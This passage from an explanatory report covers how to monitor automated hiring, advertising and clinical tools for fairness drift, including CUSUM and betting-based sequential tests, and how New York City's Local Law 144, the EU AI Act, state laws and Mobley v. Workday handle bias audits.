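| Responsible person | A named manager who can suspend the tool | Meta calculates the figures and Guidehouse, an outside firm, checks them |
| Action | Find the cause within two weeks, suspend the tool or restore the previous version, and reassess rejected applicants | Report to the outside reviewer, under court oversight until June 2026 |

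The choice of metric determines which changes the monitor can detect. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that a model can stop satisfying demographic parity even if nobody alters it. The screening tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. If the share of qualified people in group B fell from 30% to 20%, B's selection rate would fall from 38% to 32% and its impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.64, but the error rates would stay the same. A monitor of selection rates might raise an alarm that a monitor of error rates would not, and the manager would have to find out why a smaller share of B counted as qualified.

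### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An employer that runs a significance test every month and acts on any result significant at the 5% level risks frequent false alarms, because the 5% error rate applies to each test separately. If the tool treats both groups alike and the employer runs the test on each month's new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With five independent comparisons a month, it is 95%.

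False alarms still become more likely with repeated testing when each month's data is added to the earlier data. After ten tests, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising for as long as the tests continue. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. A pointwise 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one time. A uniform 95% interval has to be wider, because it has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all times at once, including future ones.

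An employer could make each test stricter than the last, for example by halving the significance level every time. The levels 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on never add up to more than 5%. But by the sixth test the level is below 0.1%, so the monitor would probably miss a moderate problem that began late.

### The cumulative-sum monitor

A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable on their own. After each period, the monitor calculates:

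S = max(0, previous S + gap − tolerance)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the limit is 0.10, and the gap between two groups is steady at 0.08:

| Period | Gap | Excess over tolerance | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 (alarm) |

A sudden gap of 0.20 would trigger the alarm in the first period, while a steady gap of 0.04 never would. The zero in the formula stops small gaps in earlier periods from offsetting larger gaps later. Without it, a year of monthly gaps of 0.02 would bring S down to −0.36, and a new gap of 0.08 would then take 16 months to trigger the alarm.

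The arithmetic treats each measured gap as exact, which is a serious weakness when groups are small. If the tool selects half of each group in the long run and 100 people from each apply every month, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of 5.6 points. This exceeds the tolerance, so the monitor would usually raise a false alarm within a year. Keeping a separate sum for each direction would reduce false alarms to roughly one every year and a half. With 1,000 applicants per group a month, they would be very rare. A higher limit also prevents false alarms but delays real ones.

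Narla tested a cumulative-sum monitor on the 21 combinations of model and dataset from the post-processing experiments, using a simulated shift. The monitor used a tolerance of 0.10 plus 0.01 of slack, and a limit of 0.10 on the accumulated excess. It flagged nine models almost immediately, because post-processing had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged five others seven or eight steps after their gaps began to widen. It never flagged the remaining seven, one of which had a gap that rose from 0.01 to almost 0.13 too late for enough excess to accumulate. Narla set the size of each shift, so the results don't measure how often real models drift.

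An employer can't simply copy a limit that worked elsewhere. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a similar monitor on simulated patients with 16 diseases. Its false alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one population did not work reliably on another.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every decision without raising the overall error rate. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the tool selects both groups equally often. Each round uses one randomly chosen applicant from each group:

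new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (a − b))

Here a is 1 if the tool selected the applicant from A and 0 if it didn't, and b is defined the same way for B. The size of the bet, λ, lies between −1 and 1, and the auditor must choose it before seeing the two decisions. With λ = 0.2, the stake grows by 20% if the tool selects only the applicant from A and shrinks by 20% if it selects only the one from B. Otherwise the stake stays the same.

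If both groups have the same selection rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is exactly 1, however λ is chosen from past results. The stake may rise or fall in a particular audit, but its average over many possible audits stays at 1.

The auditor rejects the claim of equal selection if the stake ever reaches 20. This rule has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a fair tool. To see why, suppose the auditor stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, and let q be the probability that this ever happens when the tool is fair. The stake can't fall below zero, so its average is at least 20 × q. But the average in a fair game can't exceed the starting stake of 1, so q is at most 1/20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for the whole audit, so the auditor may look at the stake every day, stop early, or continue after an unclear result.

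If the tool is unfair, the stake tends to grow exponentially. With selection rates of 50% and 38% and λ = 0.2, the stake would reach 20 after a little over 200 pairs on average. An auditor who doesn't know the size or direction of the gap has to learn λ from the results, which takes longer. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

Few organisations promise exact equality. To allow a tolerance, the auditor plays two games, one betting that A has the advantage and the other that B does. The first game replaces a − b with a − b − tolerance, and the second replaces it with b − a − tolerance. The rejection threshold for each game rises from 20 to 40, which limits the error rate to 2.5% per game and 5% overall. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting the same 12-point gap would take about 740 pairs.

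Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the conventional tests had very high false alarm rates. When their significance level was halved each time, they were usually slower than the betting test. In another experiment, a fair model was replaced with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test still detected the change faster than the corrected tests and kept its guaranteed error rate. However, it may never reject the hypothesis that a model is fair if the groups' rates diverge only briefly.

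To monitor many groups, an auditor can play a separate game for each and average the stakes. The average is also a fair game, so the limit of 20 still applies. If only one of 12 groups is at a disadvantage and the other stakes fall to almost nothing, that group's stake must reach 240 for the average to reach 20. This takes less than twice as long as reaching 20, because the stake grows exponentially. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) discusses other ways of combining such tests.

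### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Selection rates are available immediately, but error rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known. If managers rate new employees after a year, a monthly monitor that needs four bad months to trigger an alarm will do so about 16 months after the fault began. By then the employer may have used the tool on thousands of people.

An organisation often sees outcomes only for the people it selected. A bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and a welfare agency finds errors only in the claims it investigates. An employer can calculate precision from the people it hired, but not the true positive rate.

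The two figures an employer can see, selection rate and precision, may stay constant while the tool rejects a larger share of qualified applicants. The screening tool selects 380 of 1,000 applicants from group B, 240 of whom are qualified. Suppose that the following year 400 of B's 1,000 applicants are qualified, up from 300, and the tool again selects 240 qualified applicants and 140 unqualified ones. The selection rate is still 38% and precision is still 63%, but the true positive rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. The employer could not detect this fall from records of the selected applicants.

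The employer can learn about the others by interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejects. In the original example, the tool rejects 620 people from B, 60 of whom are qualified. A 20% sample would contain 124 people, of whom perhaps 12 would be qualified. Each represents five rejected applicants, so the employer would correctly estimate 60. By chance, the estimate could easily have been anywhere from about 30 to 90, which would put the true positive rate between 89% and 73%. An employer that wanted to detect small changes would need a larger sample or several years of data.

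Chugg and colleagues build the same kind of weighting into their betting test, so that an auditor can use data collected for another purpose. The weighting works only if everyone had some chance of entering the sample. If recruiters never interview anyone who scores below 30, the auditor can't use weighting to learn how those applicants would have performed. Large weights also force the auditor to make smaller bets, which delays detection.

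### Small groups and uncertain membership

A group with ten applicants a month would need almost two years to supply 200 pairs for the betting test. Pooling several small groups would speed this up but could hide a problem in one of them. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. A monitoring report should therefore include the smallest gap that the monitoring could have detected for each group.

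When some people don't report their group, a change in who reports it can look like a change in how the tool treats each group. Meta has to estimate race, and it assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. Guidehouse found, using artificial data, that the results were sensitive to this threshold. Meta's calculations also left out some views of advertisements, for example where too few people lived in an area to estimate race. Guidehouse calculated that the omissions it could measure were too small to change the verdict. It worked from totals for each advertisement because data on individual users were not available.

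### Evidence that fairness drifts

Some of the clearest evidence from a deployed system comes from property tax. Cook County, Illinois, estimates each home's value and keeps that estimate for three years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compared these estimates with sale prices. In 2017, cheaper homes in the southern suburbs were assessed too high relative to expensive ones. If one home sold for twice as much as another, its assessment was about 27% lower as a share of its price.

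Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which nearly doubled in value between 2017 and 2022, while the most expensive ones gained about a quarter. The disadvantage shrank from 27% to about 23% before the county changed any valuations. A new machine-learning model, introduced in these suburbs in 2023, had no detectable effect on the disparity. Growth had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest, so the new valuations there were too high. The same model had roughly halved the disparity in Chicago in 2021, although the statistical evidence for that is weaker in some versions of the analysis.

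Liu concludes that changes in the market, rather than fixed dates, should determine when audits happen. For the screening tool, this would mean measuring again after a recruitment campaign or a factory closure. Monthly measurements are still useful because nobody can anticipate every change that matters.

The largest study of drift comes from medicine. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured the results by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. No hospital used these models to treat patients, so the study shows how a model's fairness can change with its population when staff are not responding to its predictions.

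The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. The researchers also tested versions that they updated whenever the predicted risks stopped matching the overall outcomes. Updating returned the gap between women and men almost to its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model, and made no difference in the pneumonia model. It also made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients but didn't close the gap between them.

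A gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men but stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating the model improved the estimates more for men than for women, and the gap returned. A monitor that tracked only the gap would have shown the decline as an improvement and the update as a setback, so a report should always include each group's rate.

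Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for testing many trends, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. Even this dataset was too small to follow every group, and they compared only Black and white patients by race. They also left out the last three months of 2023 to allow time for outcomes to appear.

### Did the update help?

After an alarm, an organisation may update its model and want to know whether the gap has shrunk. Comparing this year's figure with last year's mixes the effect of the update with changes in the population. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) instead run the updated model and a preserved copy of the original on the same new cases.

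Even this comparison can mislead. When gaps are reported as absolute values, chance makes them larger on average, especially if the true gap is near zero. In one example, the true gap is zero for the original model and 5 points for the updated one. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other each period, the estimated increase would average only 3 points. Averaging over more periods would make the estimate more stable but would not correct the underestimate.

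The choice of confidence interval also matters. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu replaced one standard type of interval with another of the same width, using the same data. Most audits were inconclusive with either type, but the change raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. In 13 of those 43, an auditor would have announced a reduction in disparity that had not occurred. An organisation should therefore choose the type of interval before the update.

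In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study what an auditor can establish before a company updates its model. The company describes the set of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would preserve the current gap in selection rates. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor with enough data can find these models if the set is finite, but no auditor can do so for some sets of very flexible models. Preserving the gap is useful only if the current gap is acceptable.

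An outside monitor with limited access may need many queries for each check. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested a model whose selection rates differed by 9 points, with a tolerance of 5 points. An auditor who saw only decisions needed 2,349 queries on average, while one who saw the model's raw internal scores needed 708. However, the second auditor's test was slightly different because it compared average scores instead of decisions.

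### Does an alarm lead to repair?

An alarm protects people only if somebody acts on it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a review of clinical AI, lists as unresolved whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because its fairness has changed. Hospitals sometimes pause tools for other reasons. Davis and colleagues mention a hospital that temporarily disabled a sepsis model after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. Staff could hardly miss such a rise, but they might not notice a higher error rate for one group.

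The Meta settlement provides a rare public record of repeated measurements with fixed targets. The table shows what percentage of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views stayed within each tolerance. The earlier figures come from Guidehouse's report on the first period.

| | First period: required | First period: measured | May–August 2024: required | May–August 2024: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
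| Sex, within 10% | 82.6 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

The targets rose and Meta met them all, which suggests that a company can improve a monitored figure when a court holds it to a timetable. But an improved figure may not help the people the settlement was meant to protect. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that a company could meet these targets by "leveling down". If equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advertisement for a home, but 6,000 men and 4,000 women see it, showing it to 2,000 fewer men would remove the difference without reaching any more women. A monitoring plan can guard against this by tracking how many people in each group see the advertisement as well as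 the difference between the groups.

Other cases provide little evidence. Amsterdam stopped its pilot after poor results, but these came from a planned trial rather than an alarm during normal use. For the 82 pymetrics positions with adverse impact, it is unclear whether the company's retesting missed the problem or led to a new model. To answer that, a company would need to record each alarm's date and cause, what staff changed and the results on new applicants. The record should also show how many people the tool had wrongly rejected before the alarm and how many of them the employer contacted again.

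## What audit laws require and what they have achieved

Few companies would publish an unfavourable impact ratio, or keep records that a rejected applicant could use in court, unless a law made them. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish impact ratios. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage risks and keep records, but its rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027. Until then, researchers can study only the New York law in practice and must judge the European rules by their text.

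### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has completed a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The auditor must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city what the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it.

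The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a year of use could cost up to about $547,000.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit results. Employers must still obey other laws against discrimination, but the department doesn't enforce those and refers such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

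The department also gives auditors a lot of freedom. They may pool data from several employers, even if those employers were filling different kinds of jobs, so the averaging that hid adverse impact in 82 pymetrics positions would be lawful here. An auditor who decides there are too few past decisions may use test data, for which the department has set no standards. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they may not infer anyone's race or sex.

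A sample audit in the city's rules illustrates the 2% exemption. It gives ratios for 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity among 2,571 applicants. The only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 of 17. They make up less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could have left them out. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90, which is a statistical reason to exclude such a small group. But a group that is small in every audit may never get a published figure.

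### Why so few employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 that had posted an audit report and 13 that had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

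A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. Coverage depends on how much weight the tool's output carries in the decision. Employers judge this for themselves, so two employers using the same software can reach different conclusions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

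Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York City jobs, because of the law. This is a rare sign that the law changed an employer's practice, though nobody knows whether the hiring methods it used instead were fairer.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, and blamed industry lobbying for the narrow definition. They also found that auditors struggled to get data. The law puts duties on employers but not on vendors, who usually hold the model and its training data. The interviewees disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules on behalf of campaign groups, and some auditors declined to take part.

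An employer may also have a reason to break the law deliberately. A published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants sue, which might cost the employer far more than the fine. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

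If employers publish mainly good results, the public audits will look better than the tools in general. Wright and colleagues found that nine of the 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (Elsewhere they put the share above 0.8 at 96%, which doesn't quite match.) Yet auditors in the interviews thought that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Selective publication would explain the difference, but neither study could count the unpublished audits.

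### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, describes a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, found by early November 2024 after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the figures.

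In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the 2% that Wright and colleagues found, because their figure is a share of ratios, not of audits. An audit with every row of the city's sample tables filled in contains 23 ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios were below 0.8 and the low ones were scattered at random, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one. If the share were 4%, about 61% would. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

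Many audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real decisions, but readers often couldn't tell how many of those decisions were the employer's own. Several employers using HireVue tools appeared to have posted results from the same analysis. Another 16% of the reports used test data. Some of these contained randomly generated scores, and others had the same selection rate for every group, so their figures can't show how a tool treats real applicants.

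Tools are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. If a report doesn't give the tool's version number, readers can't tell what caused a change in a ratio. The researchers recommend that employers file every audit in a standard format in a public archive, with the tool's version and the dates the data cover.

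### How missing data can reverse a pass

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In several, it was missing for far more people than it was available for. Suppose an audit covers these 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B | Group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Selected | 200 | 90 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% | 45% |

The auditor leaves out the last column and reports an impact ratio of 45% / 50% = 0.90. But suppose 100 of the 400 people in that column belong to B, and the tool selected 25 of them. The other 300 belong to A, and the tool selected 155 of them. The full figures are then:

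| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Selected | 355 | 115 |
| Selection rate | 50.7% | 38.3% |

The ratio is now 0.76, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule, although the auditor made no mistake in the original calculation. The result depends on how many of the 100 people from B who didn't report their group were selected. The ratio would have been 0.94 if the tool had selected 45 of them, the same rate as for the rest of B, and exactly 0.80 if it had selected 30. The employer must publish the number of people whose group is unknown, but doesn't have to publish how many of them the tool selected.

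Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move each published ratio. For a given group, the true selection rate must lie between these limits:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if everyone in the unknown column belongs to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. For group B, the limits are 90 / 600 = 15% and 490 / 600 = 82%. Dividing them by group A's published rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.30 and 1.63.

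If everyone with missing data belonged to one group, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. That assumption is unlikely to hold, so the researchers also divided these people among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, which lowered the share to 28%. Both percentages reflect uncertainty in the audit results and are not estimates of how many tools discriminate. Auditors could help readers by stating how badly a tool would have to treat the people with missing data for a pass to become a failure.

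### What the city's enforcement missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's information line about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Because so many calls did not get through, the very small number of real complaints the department had received is weak evidence that employers were complying.

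The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations. The 32 came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the comparison can't show how many others were breaking the law by publishing nothing.

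The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask the city's technology office for help. But it resisted proposals to study why so few people complain, to look for violations by means other than complaints, and to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found. This account of the reply comes from Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting. The firm sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

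Sources disagree about whether the department can start investigations on its own. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let it. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. No comparable figures exist from before 2023, and the published audits cover an unknown share of the tools in use. The law did create a market for auditors and made more than 100 audits public. Researchers could find faults in these audits only because employers had to publish them.

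### The EU's rules on process

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives "high-risk" systems a long list of duties. Its high-risk uses include employment and essential services, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes, so the Act covers tools for hiring staff and for deciding who gets welfare benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which for a hiring tool is usually the vendor. Applied to the CV-screening tool from earlier sections, they might look like this:

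| Duty | What the vendor would do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify how the tool could harm applicants' rights, before release and throughout its use, and test it against measures chosen beforehand |
| Data governance | Check that the data represent the people who will apply, and look for bias in managers' ratings |
| Technical documentation | Record the design, data and test results in enough detail for a regulator to assess them |
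| Quality management | Write procedures for design, testing and changes, and state who is responsible for each |
| Monitoring | Collect information about how the tool performs in use, and correct problems |

These duties match much of what supporters of process-based auditing ask for. A vendor that followed them might discover that managers underrate people from group B, which no New York audit would reveal. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and it generally lets vendors of hiring tools assess their own compliance. Vendors must give regulators their technical documentation on request but don't have to publish it, so outside researchers may find it harder to check European vendors than New York employers.

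The EU has gone further than New York in letting companies collect the data they need to measure bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets vendors and employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary, and with safeguards. An employer could then learn more about how a tool treats each group, but applicants may still refuse to answer.

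The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's announcement *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The reason given in the regulation is that the technical standards and the national bodies needed to check compliance were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and simplified the documentation duties of smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

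No vendor has had to follow the high-risk rules yet, so their effects are unknown. New York's experience suggests that those effects will depend heavily on whether regulators check the files vendors prepare.

### Washington retreats and states step in

Local Law 144 relied partly on federal enforcement. An employer that published a low ratio risked an EEOC investigation, even though the city itself would not act on it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. That order makes an investigation less likely, as do the government's later moves against the Uniform Guidelines.

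Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state laws remain in force. The order's effect on New York's audits is hard to predict. Employers may be more willing to publish poor results if they no longer fear a federal investigation, but they also have less reason to improve the results. No study has yet compared audits from before and after the order.

Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that Illinois employers have been liable since 1 January 2026 if their use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect. The law also prohibits them from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, but in June 2026 the state postponed the rules on how to do so. Because the law doesn't require an audit, an employer might not measure its tool's effects until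 somebody complains.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, also emphasises notice. Employers will have to disclose the tool's name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses, and the sources of that data. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to make employers explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. The law doesn't require bias audits either, but a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test their tools and keep the results, although a court would still have to judge the quality of the test.

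The table shows how each law would apply to the screening tool in the two-group example, if A and B were racial groups.

| Law | Applies from | Must anyone calculate the impact ratio? | What follows from a ratio of 0.76? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yes, every year | The employer must publish it |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No | The employer may be liable for discrimination |
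| Connecticut | October 2027 | No, but testing may count as evidence | The employer may be liable for discrimination |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Not specifically, but the vendor must look for bias | The vendor must decide whether it indicates unlawful bias and respond |

### Mobley v. Workday

None of the three US laws lets a rejected applicant inspect the vendor's records, but a lawsuit might. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, disadvantages people because of their race, age or disability. The case began in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

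In May 2025 a federal court in California gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over could join. Plaintiffs can clear this first step fairly easily, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The case then moves to discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. After that, Workday can ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge will examine the evidence more strictly.

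The court rejected Workday's argument that the applicants' claims were too different to combine. Workday had argued this partly because a tool might train itself on each employer's own staff. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court found that using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was enough of a common policy at this stage. It also held that differences in qualifications didn't matter yet, because all the applicants claimed to have lost the chance to compete on equal terms.

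Workday's argument may matter more at the next step. If its tools vary between customers, as the pymetrics models varied between positions, the court will need separate results for different employers and jobs.

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join *Mobley v. Workday*, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs. A court order the day before the deadline attracted a lot of comment but changed little, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

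A more significant ruling came in June 2026. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that the court let claims under California's employment law continue, even for people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. The court also held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. If that view prevails, vendors could face the kind of responsibility that Local Law 144 places only on employers.

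The court dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added them too late. It let a disability claim proceed. One plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as employment gaps. New York's audits would not detect this, since they cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

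Discovery could provide two kinds of evidence that outsiders seldom have at the same time. Workday's customers could supply the tool's recommendation for each applicant, and Workday could supply its test results, validation studies and records of changes to the software. With both, an expert could measure a disparity and look for its cause. But the people who joined the case are not a random sample of applicants, so the expert would also need data on everyone else who applied.

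The public may not see this evidence, because courts can seal commercial records and the parties could settle before trial. Future plaintiffs may also have less help. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, but has since deleted that guidance.
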